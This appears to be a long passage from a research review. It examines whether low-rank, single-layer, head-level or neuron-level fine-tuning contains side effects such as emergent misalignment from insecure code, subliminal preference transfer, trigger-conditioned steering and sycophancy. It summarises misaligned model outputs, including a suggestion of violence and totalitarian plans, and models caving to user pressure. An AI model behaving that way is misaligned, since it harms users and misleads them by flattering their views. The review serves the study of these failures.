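Training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' questions across the eight models, but the same models had a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. So a misalignment rate that stays near zero at every rank, as Drake and Eberstadt found for their 7B and 14B models, doesn't show that training left the models' character unchanged.

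The standard misalignment rate tracked the overall size of the change fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84, but was much worse at showing which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Two LoRA ranks could therefore have the same misalignment rate but quite different side effects, and none of the rank experiments would have detected the difference.

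### Model size

Rank had little visible effect on Drake and Eberstadt's smaller models. In the models with 7 and 14 billion weights, misalignment stayed at about 2% or less at every rank tested. Only the 32-billion-weight model had high rates at low ranks.

The same rank is a tighter restriction on a larger model, but the difference is too small to explain why one model reached 10.4% and the other stayed near the floor. The 7B and 32B models pass lists of 3,584 and 5,120 numbers between their layers. For a square matrix of that width, a rank-one update trains numbers equal to 0.056% of the matrix's size in the 7B model and 0.039% in the 32B model. Those percentages differ by a factor of about 1.4, while the ranks in the experiment span a 64-fold range.

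Larger models may be more likely to become misaligned when trained on insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment across 13 models, and the effect was consistent only above 200 billion weights. But the correlation depends heavily on a few very large models, and the size used for GPT-4o was an outside estimate.

Their test may also have been too coarse to detect effects like Drake and Eberstadt's. They scored 720 completions from each model on a ten-point scale and compared averages. If 3.4% of a model's answers fell from a score of 9 to a score of 1, its average would drop by only about 0.27. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's average fell by 0.29 and 0.24 in its two runs, and neither drop was statistically significant. So the apparent threshold at 200 billion weights may partly result from the test's inability to detect small effects.

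Smaller models can also become broadly misaligned. When the same experimenters trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, although the larger ones changed more. Rao and colleagues' 14B model became misaligned after training on financial advice, whereas Drake and Eberstadt saw little effect from insecure code at that size.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and misalignment across their 13 datasets. The most susceptible model was Ministral-3-14B, with an average shift of 0.565, compared with 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B. Qwen3-8B changed slightly more than Qwen3-32B. Their largest model had 70 billion weights, so their results don't conflict with a stronger effect above 200 billion. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost ability.

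Ranks are also hard to compare across models because a rank of 32 may restrict one model much more than another of similar size. Qwen3.8-27B, the least susceptible model that Domingues and colleagues tested, had an average shift of only 0.001. They suggest that its unusual design could be the reason, since LoRA reached the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers.

### What a matched comparison would need

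None of the three studies controlled all the main confounds.

| Confound | Cundy | Drake and Eberstadt | Rao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Not reported | Varied for full fine-tuning only | Twice as high at rank 1 |
| α | Not reported | Not reported for the rank runs | 256 at rank 1, 64 at rank 32 |
| Task learning | Measured but not matched | Measured but not matched | Not compared |
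| Answers in code | Noted but not corrected | Separate rate for prose | Unlikely with this data |
| Denominator | One rate | All answers and coherent prose | One rate |

A better experiment would use one model and one dataset, attach LoRA to the same components at every rank, and include full fine-tuning. The experimenters would tune the learning rate at each rank and report α. They would also train a control model on secure code at every rank, because rank might affect how much a model changes even when the data is harmless.

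The experimenters would then save each model many times during training and plot broad misalignment against performance on a fixed set of coding tasks. If low rank favours a broad change, the low-rank curve should lie above the others at the same level of task performance. If low-rank models only learn the task faster or train for longer after learning it, the curves should lie much closer together once the experimenters account for that. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues made a similar comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning on unsafe advice and found little difference. Nobody has done this for insecure code, where the two main studies disagree.

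The experiment would also need a lot of data, because the rates are so low. Experimenters would need about 1,100 answers at each rank to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 2% from one of 4%, even if every answer were independent. Repeated answers to the same eight questions are not independent, so adding new questions would help more than collecting more answers to the old ones. Each rank would need several training runs, since 1,100 answers from one model can't show how much the result depends on the random seed.

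## Whether an adapter in one layer keeps the change local

A low-rank update limits the kind of change training can make, and a single-layer adapter also limits where the weights can change. This might contain side effects if different layers do different jobs, because a developer could train the layer that matters for the target trait and leave the rest alone. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives this idea some support. In models with 1 to 32 billion weights, the middle layers stayed stable during fine-tuning, while the final layers were highly sensitive. Training only a block of middle layers beat standard LoRA by up to 10.2% on GSM8K, and the researchers conclude that effective alignment is localised in the architecture. But this result is about where training works best, and training one layer may still have effects everywhere.

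### How a change in one layer reaches the others

The main reason to doubt that the effects stay local is the residual stream, a running total that carries information through the model. Each layer reads the total, computes something from it and adds the result. An adapter's output goes into the same total, so every later layer reads that too. If the adapter adds a vector δ, the final total changes by

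δ + Σ [fⱼ(hⱼ + Δⱼ) − fⱼ(hⱼ)]

Σ covers every layer j after the adapter, hⱼ is the total that layer j would receive without the adapter, Δⱼ is the change in that total, and fⱼ is the layer's computation. The first term is the adapter's contribution, and the rest comes from layers whose weights are frozen. Suppose the total is a single number, the adapter adds 0.2, and each of the next two layers adds half of whatever it receives. The change grows to 0.3 after the first layer and 0.45 after the second, although neither layer's weights have changed.

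The change might not spill over to other prompts, because later layers might not use it or might cancel it, or because the adapter might add almost nothing when a prompt has nothing to do with code. But, as with a rank-one update, training only on coding requests doesn't penalise an adapter that also changes the model's activations on other prompts.

### Single-layer adapters trained on insecure code

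The June 2025 online write-up on single-layer adapters, mentioned earlier, reports the most direct test. The experimenters put adapters on blocks 20, 30, 40 and 50 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and trained each one separately on Betley and colleagues' insecure code, at ranks 4 and 32. They numbered the model's 64 blocks from zero, so these were layers 21, 31, 41 and 51.

Misalignment was strong with an adapter at layer 21 or 41, moderate at layer 31 and almost absent at layer 51. The experimenters read the answers to check that some were really misaligned, and in one the model suggested violence to a user who was fed up with her husband. So training a single layer out of 64 can change a model's character broadly.

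The differences between layers are less certain, because the experimenters judged them from scatter plots of alignment and coherence scores and didn't report misalignment rates. Every adapter made the model less coherent, and the layer-21 models gave an especially large number of incoherent answers, including unrequested code. Answers that score near zero on both scales tend to be garbled, so including them in a plot can make the behaviour look worse than it is. The judge, GPT-4o, also often gave round scores, including a coherence score of exactly 50 for many answers. Because 50 is the usual coherence cutoff for counting an answer as misaligned, a slightly stricter judge could remove many answers from the count.

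Misalignment was generally stronger at rank 32 than at rank 4. This fits both the view that a smaller update protects the model and Cundy's prediction of a peak at an intermediate rank. A rank-4 adapter in one layer has very little capacity, so it may also have learned less about writing insecure code.

### Steering vectors taken from the adapters

The experimenters then tested whether each adapter was just adding a fixed vector to the residual stream. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on an unrelated task and took the difference between their activations at the trained layer for each token. The differences pointed in more similar directions at rank 32 than at rank 4, so they used only the rank-32 adapters. For each layer, they kept the differences with above-average similarity to the others and averaged them into one steering vector.

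Adding these vectors to the original model caused misalignment only after the experimenters multiplied them by about 150 at layer 21, 35 at layer 31 and 20 at layer 41. The steered models gave the same kinds of answers as the fine-tuned ones, such as contempt for women and totalitarian plans for ruling the world, and sometimes produced insecure code. But scaling a vector enough to match an adapter's level of misalignment left the model less coherent than it was with the adapter. The experimenters concluded that one vector captures only part of the effect, and that emergent misalignment may involve several directions and several layers.

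The large scaling factors are evidence that the adapter doesn't add the same vector to every token, since a factor of one would then reproduce its effect. The experimenters suggest that the early vectors might be small compared with the activations around them. But the adapter's additions on that text were just as small, and it worked without any scaling. More likely, the adapter adds much more on the prompts that produce misaligned answers, or the average leaves out directions that matter.

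In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), the extracted directions were also a poor substitute for the adapter. Directions taken from a rank-one LoRA trained for reasoning had noticeable effects only at more than 50 times the normal size of the activations, and the steering results were inconclusive. That factor isn't comparable with the figures above, which are relative to the extracted vector.

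The vector from layer 51 caused no visible misalignment, even though that adapter's additions were very consistent across tokens. So an adapter can push consistently in a direction that has nothing to do with misalignment.

### When an adapter does act like a single vector

The evidence for a constant vector is stronger on other tasks. In the Gemma 3 12B experiments described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that a single-layer adapter pushed nearly every token along one line. Their comparison of single-layer adapters with adapters in every layer is more relevant to whether the change stays local.

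In the task with risky and safe options, the model had to identify its own attitude to risk. An adapter in a single layer between about 20 and 30 did as well as adapters in every layer, and layer 22 was best. In another task, the model learned to predict the outputs of the function 3x + 2, which had a meaningless codename, and then had to describe the function. One adapter in an early layer produced a lot of generalisation, while adapters in every layer produced almost none.

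Training one layer therefore made the learning spread further beyond the training task. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because a single-layer adapter is less prone to overfitting. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of layers, because they trained three matrices per layer when they adapted every layer but only one in the single-layer version.

They also extracted vectors from the adapters. On the function task, these vectors worked in early layers but gave more variable results and generalised less well than the adapters. Vectors they trained directly did better. Those trained for the same function had fairly low cosine similarity across random seeds, so quite different directions can produce the same behaviour. These results weaken the conclusion that no single vector could reproduce emergent misalignment, because the experimenters in the insecure-code study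 tried only vectors averaged from an adapter, and one trained directly on the insecure code might have worked better.

Trained steering vectors can also have a large effect on mathematical reasoning. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), they improved it nearly as much as full fine-tuning did, and LoRA closed most of the remaining gap.

Even a truly constant vector need not change behaviour everywhere. Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make the model choose risky options only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They added the same vector to the last token whether or not the trigger was there, yet the model behaved correctly on almost all new examples of the training task. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes the queries of later attention heads, so it has a large effect only when the trigger is present. When they restored the original model's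 attention queries in all layers, the trigger stopped working. How far a single-layer change reaches therefore depends heavily on how the frozen layers process it.

### Hidden preferences and early layers

Another test comes from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that has no apparent connection with it. In the standard design, from Cloud and colleagues (2025), a "teacher" model instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers. A "student" that starts from the same original model trains on those lists and often comes to prefer owls as well. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) used a teacher that loved cats in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. The student named cats as its favourite 87% of the time after rank-one training across the layers and 3% of the time after full fine-tuning.

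It is less clear whether training one early layer can transmit a preference. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, report that training the first layer was enough in earlier experiments on text-only models. They tried to reproduce this in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which handles both images and text. They trained one teacher model to prefer pictures of pandas and a control teacher to have no such preference. Both teachers counted shapes in unrelated images and wrote numbers from a range that depended on the count. The researchers then trained student models on these numbers and had them choose among pictures of six animals.

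| Where the student had adapters | Control student chose panda | Biased student chose panda | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All language layers | 31.67% | 41.58% | +9.92 (7.83 to 12.08) |
| First language layer only | 34.08% | 31.50% | −2.58 (−4.17 to −1.00) |

With only the first layer trainable, the preference didn't transfer, and the biased student chose pandas slightly less often than the control. This result covers one animal in one model that also processes images, so it doesn't refute the results on text-only models. Both first-layer students could still recognise every panda, but they may not have learned enough from the teacher's numbers to pick up the preference, so the result doesn't show that the restriction contained it.

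*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that early layers matter. Nief and colleagues trained adapters throughout Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then switched most of them off. They recovered most of the learned preference with only the feed-forward adapters in the first half of the layers, active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. Copying the outputs of those components into a model without the preference also produced it when done at many positions in the text, but not at the last token before the answer. They infer that attention has to process the signal before it can affect the answer. This is what we would expect from the residual-stream argument, but these adapters were trained together, and one trained alone might not produce the preference.

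A change that is local inside the model can also have broad effects on behaviour. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) gave a teacher model a bias by adding a vector at chosen layers, then trained a student on numbers the teacher generated. The student's activations shifted along the same vector, most strongly near the layers where the teacher had been steered. The student still expressed the bias when asked about its favourite animal, a subject that never came up in training.

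Researchers disagree about how often a single vector explains these transfers. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that it usually does, even when the teacher's bias comes from a prompt. Resetting a student's activations along one direction to the original model's values removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, froze the student and trained only a vector at one layer. This transmitted the preference more strongly than LoRA adapters in every layer when the data came from a steered teacher, but failed when the data came from a prompted teacher, although LoRA still succeeded.

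These results conflict less than they seem to. Hadley and Gultepe trained their vectors at one fixed layer in each of two models, while Blank and colleagues used other models for their main tests and chose the layer that worked best. Blank and colleagues also say that the vector doesn't account for the whole effect. A prompt changes activations in every layer, so a vector at one layer may summarize those changes well in some cases and poorly in others.

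### Why a late layer may show no spillover

The adapter at layer 51 is the best candidate for a confined change, since it caused almost no visible misalignment. It may have learned to write insecure code without affecting anything else, or it may have failed to learn the task, in which case there was little change to confine. A developer who mistook failure for confinement and trained the same layer harder, or on an easier task, might get the wider misalignment they were trying to avoid.

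In experiments on other tasks, adapters in late layers often do fail to learn. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) trained single-layer adapters on a task involving sums in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Adapters in layers up to about 14 solved 95% to 100% of the held-out problems, even at low rank. Adapters in later layers barely improved on the original model.

*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) suggests that late adapters may fail when the layers that could use their output have already run. The experiments used Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs text through the same stack of layers several times. With four passes and an adapter active only in the last one, the model handled about 21.6 lines of a problem when the adapter was at layer 6 and 2.6 when it was at layer 20, compared with 2.5 with no adapter. But when the layer-20 adapter was active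 in every pass, the model handled at least 24 lines, because the middle layers could work on the adapter's output in the next pass.

The layer-20 adapter did learn the right answer format, so training loss could fall even if a late adapter hadn't learned the task. For example, an adapter trained on insecure code could lower the loss by making the model reply in code, without making that code less secure.

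The late-layer explanation is plausible for layer 51 but unproven. Only 13 layers come after it, compared with 43 after layer 21. But layer 41 is also in the second half of the model, and its adapter caused strong misalignment. Layer 51 is also just inside the middle range that Zhao and colleagues recommend for training, from 20% to 80% of a model's depth.

To settle the question, experimenters would need to measure how often each adapted model writes insecure code on new coding requests, alongside its broad misalignment rate. If the layer-51 model writes insecure code about as often as the layer-21 model but gives far fewer misaligned answers, the adapter has confined the change. If the layer-51 model writes insecure code no more often than the original model, it has failed to learn the task. As in the rank comparisons, the experimenters should count flaws only in working code and report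 misalignment among coherent prose answers.

Researchers should also repeat the measurement during training, since misalignment can appear after the model has learned most of the task, as in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The change from a late-layer adapter could therefore look confined only because training stopped too soon.

The closest thing to such a comparison is Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues' test on unsafe medical advice. Training the top three layers led to less spread, relative to how much the model learned, than training the bottom three, so a failure to learn can't easily explain the difference. Training only late layers may therefore reduce the spread somewhat, but the change still reached a subject that wasn't in the training data.

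## Whether tuning selected heads or neurons isolates sycophancy

Each layer of Llama-2-13B has 40 attention heads, so if only one or two affect the target trait, training even a single layer changes the others unnecessarily. Pinpoint tuning, the method of Chen and colleagues, instead trains selected individual heads from anywhere in the model and freezes everything else.

The method was applied to one form of sycophancy, in which the model answers a factual question, the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model apologises and often changes its answer. Before any training, Llama-2-13B abandoned 81% of its correct answers when challenged like this.

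### How pinpoint tuning selects heads

The first step, path patching, measures how much each head contributes to the apology. Chen and colleagues ran the model on a conversation that ended with the user's objection, then on the same conversation with the user agreeing instead. They reran the first conversation but replaced one head's output with its output from the second. If this made an apology less likely, the head carried some information about the user's doubt.

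They scored the model's preference for beginning its reply with "Apologies" or with "Yes", as in "Yes, I'm sure":

F = y(Apologies) / [y(Apologies) + y(Yes)]

effect of a head = (F after the swap − F before the swap) / F before the swap

Here y is the model's score for that first token. If swapping one head's output lowers F from 0.80 to 0.76, the head's effect is −5%. In Llama-2-13B, one head in layer 31 had an effect of −5.1% and one in layer 16 had −3.8%. Only about 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect.

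During each swap, the researchers held every other head at its original output, so the score measures only that head's direct effect on the reply. A head that matters because a later head uses its output could get a low score and stay frozen.

In the second step, the researchers checked the ranking by knocking out heads. Starting from the top of the list, they replaced each head's output with its average over conversations in which the user agreed. As they knocked out more heads, the rate of apologies fell from 100% to 18%. Accuracy after the challenge rose from 30% to 44%, or to 40% according to a figure caption in the same paper. This is good evidence that the heads help produce the apology. But the researchers didn't knock out random heads for comparison, so some of the effect might come from disabling heads in general.

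In the last step, they trained only the 64 highest-ranked of the model's 1,600 heads. Those 64 heads contain 168 million weights, about 1.3% of the model's total. In some training examples, the model defends a correct answer against the user's objection, and in the others it admits a mistake and corrects it.

### Evidence that sycophancy depends on attention heads

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, looked for the same behaviour in two newer models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They used linear probes (simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations) to distinguish conversations in which the model abandoned a correct answer from those in which it kept one.

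In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream was 99.6% accurate at layer 15, and one on the feed-forward activations reached 97.3% near layer 10. Among individual attention heads, only a small group in the middle layers allowed accurate predictions. A probe can succeed by detecting the wording of an apology, so its accuracy doesn't show what caused the model to change its answer. The residual stream's higher probe accuracy therefore doesn't show that it is the best place to intervene.

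Steering is a better test of cause. Genadi and colleagues moved the activations away from the direction each probe had found and measured how often the model still abandoned correct answers. In Llama, the rate fell from 51.7% to 25.0% when they steered the best heads, but only to about 44% when they steered the residual stream or the feed-forward activations. Steering heads in a random direction lowered the rate to 42.7%, so most of the reduction depended on using the probes' direction. The evidence from Gemma is weaker. Steering the heads lowered the rate from 40.7% to 34.4%, and it made almost no difference on a set of school science questions (52.4% and 51.5%).

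Both teams also found that these heads attend strongly to the user's objection. In Llama-2-13B, the 64 selected heads gave it an average attention score of 0.46, compared with 0.15 for other heads. A small share of heads therefore seems likely to have an unusually large influence on this kind of sycophancy.

However, a head that affects sycophancy can also have other uses. In Gemma, about a third of the 32 heads that best predicted sycophancy were also among the 32 that best predicted whether an answer was true. Genadi and colleagues could still steer along the sycophancy direction without moving along the truthfulness direction, because the two directions were only weakly related. Pinpoint tuning is less precise than this steering because it trains the selected heads' weights, which can change whatever else those heads do.

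### Training 64 heads or every weight

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on the same data in several ways. The second column of the table below shows what they call truthfulness, the share of initially correct answers that the model kept when challenged.

| Training | Correct answers kept | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.89% | 64.24% | 33.89% |
| Every weight | 84.06% | 60.92% | 25.32% |
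| 64 selected heads | 86.72% | 65.33% | 35.48% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 79.66% | 65.98% | 37.91% |
| Every weight, then 98.71% of changes dropped | 84.34% | 60.96% | 26.91% |
| LoRA on the selected heads only | 86.21% | 66.72% | 36.92% |

Full fine-tuning and pinpoint tuning reduced sycophancy about equally, but only full fine-tuning made the model worse at math. The fully fine-tuned model's GSM8K score fell by 8.57 points, while the pinpoint-tuned model's rose by 1.59, which is small enough to be chance. The KL divergence on web text was 0.0026 after pinpoint tuning, about 18 times smaller than the 0.0476 after full fine-tuning. Since both models had learned to keep their answers, the pinpoint-tuned model can't have preserved its abilities just by learning less.

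Full fine-tuning also made the model worse at answering questions before any challenge. Its first-answer accuracy on the sycophancy test fell from 48.96% to 34.27%, but only to 46.99% with pinpoint tuning. The truthfulness score doesn't reflect this loss because it counts only questions the model got right at first. After the challenge, the fully fine-tuned model answered 32.12% of questions correctly, hardly better than the original model's 30.34%, while the pinpoint-tuned model answered 47.55% correctly.

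Pinpoint tuning's advantage mostly disappeared in a different family of models, Qwen. Full fine-tuning barely affected Qwen-14B's GSM8K score, lowering it by 0.15 points, while pinpoint tuning lowered it by 1.36. Pinpoint tuning reduced sycophancy slightly more (the model kept 86.46% of its correct answers, against 81.32% with full fine-tuning). In Qwen-72B, the two methods were nearly equal on sycophancy as well.

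Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen's original training made it more robust, but the learning rate is another possible reason. For full fine-tuning, they used a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ on the 7B and 14B Qwen models, a tenth of the rate they used on Llama and Mistral. Perhaps Llama would also have kept its mathematical ability at the lower rate. They chose the settings through a search, which makes an obviously bad choice less likely, but they don't report how the damage changed with the learning rate. The Llama result therefore shows that pinpoint tuning did better than one full fine-tuning run, and the Qwen result suggests that a lower learning rate might have removed much of the difference.

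### Random heads, ordinary LoRA and dropped changes

Training 64 selected heads instead of every weight changes both the number of trainable weights and how the researchers chose them. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues also trained 64 random heads, and repeated this five times. These models kept an average of 74.05% of their correct answers, with a standard deviation of 4.73 points.

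Random selection therefore produced about 81% of the improvement that path patching did. A random set of 64 would contain only two or three of the heads that path patching selected, on average, so overlap probably can't explain this. Tuning almost any set of heads seems to give most of the improvement, even though a few heads have an unusually large effect on the original model. Training other heads can apparently counteract that effect.

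The selected heads still did 12.7 points better than the random average. The 32 highest-ranked heads alone reached 76.77%, slightly better than 64 random ones. Results from random sets also varied a lot, so a developer who chose heads at random might get an unusually poor set.

But pinpoint tuning is meant to protect the rest of the model, and the random control hardly tests whether it does. Chen and colleagues didn't report GSM8K scores or KL divergence for the random sets. They did report first-answer accuracy, which averaged 49.49% for random heads, compared with 46.99% for the selected ones and 48.96% for the original model. This single measure gives no sign that selecting heads protects ability better than choosing them at random.

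Ordinary LoRA also casts doubt on the need for selection, because at rank 16 it preserved ability about as well as pinpoint tuning, as the earlier results on retention suggest it would. But it kept seven percentage points fewer correct answers, and applying LoRA only to the selected heads recovered nearly all of that difference without a clear loss of ability. So selection seems to have made LoRA more effective against sycophancy, unless the ordinary LoRA run needed a learning rate different from the one used, which the paper doesn't give.

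Chen and colleagues fully fine-tuned the model, then randomly discarded 98.71% of the individual weight changes, which left about as many changes as pinpoint tuning made. The model still lost almost as much ability as it did after ordinary full fine-tuning. This looks at first like strong evidence for selecting which parts to tune. Chen and colleagues conclude that a developer must find the relevant parts before tuning a small share of the weights.

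That conclusion doesn't follow, because this method enlarges the changes it keeps. It divides each one by the share that survives:

enlarged change = original change / (1 − 0.9871) ≈ 77.5 × original change

Suppose training moved 10,000 weights by 0.0001 each. The method resets about 9,871 of them and moves the remaining 129 by about 0.00775, so the total change stays close to 1. It is meant to imitate the fully fine-tuned model with fewer changed weights, and here it reproduced the side effects too. Changing few weights therefore doesn't guarantee little damage. The test doesn't show what happens when a developer freezes a random 98.71% of the weights before training, since training would then have to fit the task by changing only the rest.

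The researchers also tried tuning the feed-forward layer with the largest direct effect along with the 64 heads. First-answer accuracy fell from 46.99% to 43.58%, and the model kept slightly fewer correct answers. Feed-forward layers seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge, so freezing them may explain part of pinpoint tuning's success. If so, tuning random heads should have the same benefit, because it also leaves those layers frozen.

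### Spillover that head selection didn't prevent

Ma and colleagues' experiments, described at the start, showed that a model can become less sycophantic and also harder to correct. Chen and colleagues don't report how often their models fixed wrong answers after a challenge, but we can calculate this from their other scores. For every 100 questions, the pinpoint-tuned model first gets about 47 right and keeps 40.7 of those answers after the challenge. It then has 47.5 right in total, so it must have corrected about 6.8 of its 53 wrong answers, or 13%.

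| Weights trained in Llama-2-13B | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers corrected (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 41% |
| Top 8 heads | 38% | 36% |
| Top 16 heads | 69% | 21% |
| Top 32 heads | 77% | 16% |
| Top 64 heads | 87% | 13% |
| 64 random heads | 74% | 18% |
| Every weight | 84% | 5% |

As the model kept more of its correct answers, it also kept more of its wrong ones, even though the training data included examples of admitting and correcting mistakes. Tuning random heads gave almost exactly the result one would expect from the top 16 and top 32 heads. Selecting heads moved the model further along this trade-off without improving it.

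The figures probably overstate the harm. The user's challenge contains no evidence, and a model that always changes its answer to a multiple-choice question will sometimes pick the right one by luck, so some of the original model's 41% was not worth preserving. Ma and colleagues' test, which gives the model a note supporting the right answer, would measure the harm better.

Full fine-tuning did worse than training a limited set of heads, correcting only 5% of wrong answers. The advantage of training fewer heads again didn't carry over to Qwen-14B, where the same calculation gives 31% before training, 14% after full fine-tuning and 13% after pinpoint tuning.

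A smaller experiment found spillover in the other direction, from mathematics to sycophancy. Chen and colleagues used path patching to find 64 heads related to mathematics and trained only those on mathematical problems. The GSM8K score rose from 33.89% to 43.52%, but the training also affected behaviour that the researchers had linked to a different set of heads. When challenged on correct answers, the model refused to admit a mistake 20% of the time, compared with almost never before. It kept only 24% of its correct answers, up from 19%, so the main change was in how it replied to the challenge.

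Averaging the weight changes from the mathematics and sycophancy models produced a model that scored 40.41% on GSM8K and kept 87.69% of its correct answers, so the two updates didn't interfere much. This is encouraging for developers who want to combine edits, but it doesn't show that either edit left other traits unchanged.

The intended change was also narrower than the word "sycophancy" suggests. The training taught the model to stand by factual answers but hardly affected its tendency to agree with opinions. Chen and colleagues tested this tendency with survey questions about politics, philosophy and language research, in which the user first states an opinion. The original model chose the answer matching the user's view 83.46% of the time, compared with 80.73% after full fine-tuning and 81.29% after pinpoint tuning.

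### Tuning neurons in *A Few Bad Neurons*

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, made a finer selection and worked with the feed-forward layers that Chen and colleagues had frozen. They studied Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and generated pairs of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to factual questions. In each sycophantic example, the prompt contains a false belief and the answer agrees with it.

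They selected weights in four steps:

1. They passed the activations of several layers through existing sparse autoencoders and recorded each feature's average and maximum strength.
2. They trained a linear probe on these features to recognise sycophantic answers. A feature with a large probe weight is a strong sign of sycophancy, or of its absence.
3. They used the autoencoders to translate the probe's weights back into the model's own activations, which gave a score for each "neuron".
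4. They kept the highest-scoring neurons that together made up 20% of the total score. This came to 3.2% of the neurons in the 2B model and 2.8% in the 9B model.

They use "neuron" to mean a position in the list of numbers that enters the feed-forward part of a layer, whereas the word usually means a single unit inside that part. They scored these positions and, for each one selected, trained the weights that read from it and the weights that write back to it. Those weights connect to every unit inside the feed-forward part, so the update may be less targeted than "neuron" suggests.

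The researchers used a gradient mask to block gradient updates to the other weights. They also used weight decay, and they don't mention turning it off for those weights.

Their loss had three parts:

total loss = training loss + α × (KL divergence from the original model) + β × (entropy of the output)

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, and α and β set the strength of each added term. A KL penalty can limit side effects even when every weight is trainable. The researchers don't report a run with the same loss and either no mask or a random mask, so any protection could have come from the penalty rather than the mask.

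However, they compare two ways of choosing neurons. In the second, they trained the probe on raw activations instead of autoencoder features and kept the rest of the training the same. This probe gave high weights to quite different neurons. The table shows how often each model preferred the answer that agreed with the user on the same three kinds of survey question.

| Questions | Model | Before | Neurons chosen with autoencoder | Neurons chosen without it |
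|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language research | 2B | 91.26% | 50.00% | 50.32% |
| | 9B | 98.59% | 83.36% | 79.88% |
| Philosophy | 2B | 90.35% | 50.15% | 53.98% |
| | 9B | 98.71% | 60.81% | 69.56% |
| Politics | 2B | 50.22% | 79.60% | 86.41% |
| | 9B | 74.20% | 86.13% | 92.18% |

According to the paper's text, the method reduced sycophancy on all three kinds of question, but the table shows that agreement with users on political questions rose by 29 points in the 2B model and 12 points in the 9B model. The 2B model had shown no clear tendency to agree with users about politics before the training, so the method seems to have created one. A developer who read only the text, or tested only the other two subjects, would have missed the increase.

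Tuning either set of neurons produced the same pattern, with large falls on two subjects and a rise on the third. This suggests that the training data and loss, which both versions shared, mattered more than the choice of neurons. Tuning a randomly chosen set of neurons would test this properly, but comparing two quite different selections is a partial substitute.

The results on other tests are mixed too. On a set of 53 open-ended prompts, the 2B model chose the sycophantic answer as often as before where that was the labelled answer, and it did worse on the neutral cases. The 9B model's rate on the sycophantic cases rose from 33% to 44%, a change of only three prompts. The text nevertheless reports a reduction on this set. On a separate benchmark, both models shifted their position less to match the user's but became more accepting of delusional statements.

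It is also unclear how well the probe identified sycophancy, because the paper reports an accuracy of 93% to 100% in some places and about 80% in others. For the probe on raw activations, it reports both 100% and about 60%.

None of the results tables includes a test of general ability, although the paper presents the method as a way to avoid side effects. This omission makes even the good results harder to interpret, because a model that ignores the user's opinion would score about 50% on a choice between two answers, but so would a model that no longer distinguished between them. O'Brien and colleagues warn that training only a few neurons can easily go too far and cause catastrophic forgetting.

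They also tried pinpoint tuning with 48 heads on both Gemma models. It changed each of the three survey scores by less than 1.5 points, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the method has little effect on opinion questions. But the two methods used different training data, so this isn't evidence that neurons are a better target than heads.

### A re-test on true-or-false questions

In August 2026, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy tested pinpoint tuning again in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. They used it as one of several comparisons for their main subject, a reward called the Bayesian Truth Serum. This reward favours answers that turn out to be more common than the model predicted, so training doesn't require known correct answers.

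The researchers trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on 800 true-or-false questions. Each question appeared once alone and once after a statement from the user that pushed towards the wrong answer. They measured sycophancy as the share of answers that changed when the statement was present. They used path patching to rank the model's 576 attention heads, then trained the top 32 with rank-8 LoRA updates. After every step, they reset the rest of each update to zero so that no other head changed.

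They also ran the knockout comparison that was missing from the original work. The score for the sycophantic answer was 0.43 with the 32 selected heads switched off and 0.59 with 32 random heads switched off. This supports the idea that path patching finds heads that matter for this behaviour in particular. The comparison would be more informative with a score for the intact model and more than one random set. The researchers also didn't train the random heads.

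After training, they tested the model with two sets of instructions. The first, used in training, asked only for an answer. The second also asked the model to predict what percentage of people would answer "true". The table compares pinpoint tuning with a LoRA update to the attention weights of the whole model, both trained on the same 1,600 examples.

| Trained heads | Instructions | Answers changed by the user's statement | Accuracy with statement | Accuracy without statement |
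|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 selected | Same as in training | 24% → 3% | 77% → 96% | 97% → 99% |
| | New | 27% → 19% | 73% → 61% | 91% → 76% |
| All | Same as in training | 24% → 1% | 77% → 99% | 97% → 98% |
| | New | 27% → 2% | 73% → 95% | 91% → 97% |

With the familiar instructions, both methods nearly eliminated sycophancy. With the new ones, pinpoint tuning had a much smaller effect, which could be due to chance, and the model became 15 points worse at answering even when the user expressed no opinion. Sampling noise alone can't explain that drop. Formatting errors don't explain it either, because the software could read all of the model's answers. Updating all heads still worked well with the new instructions.

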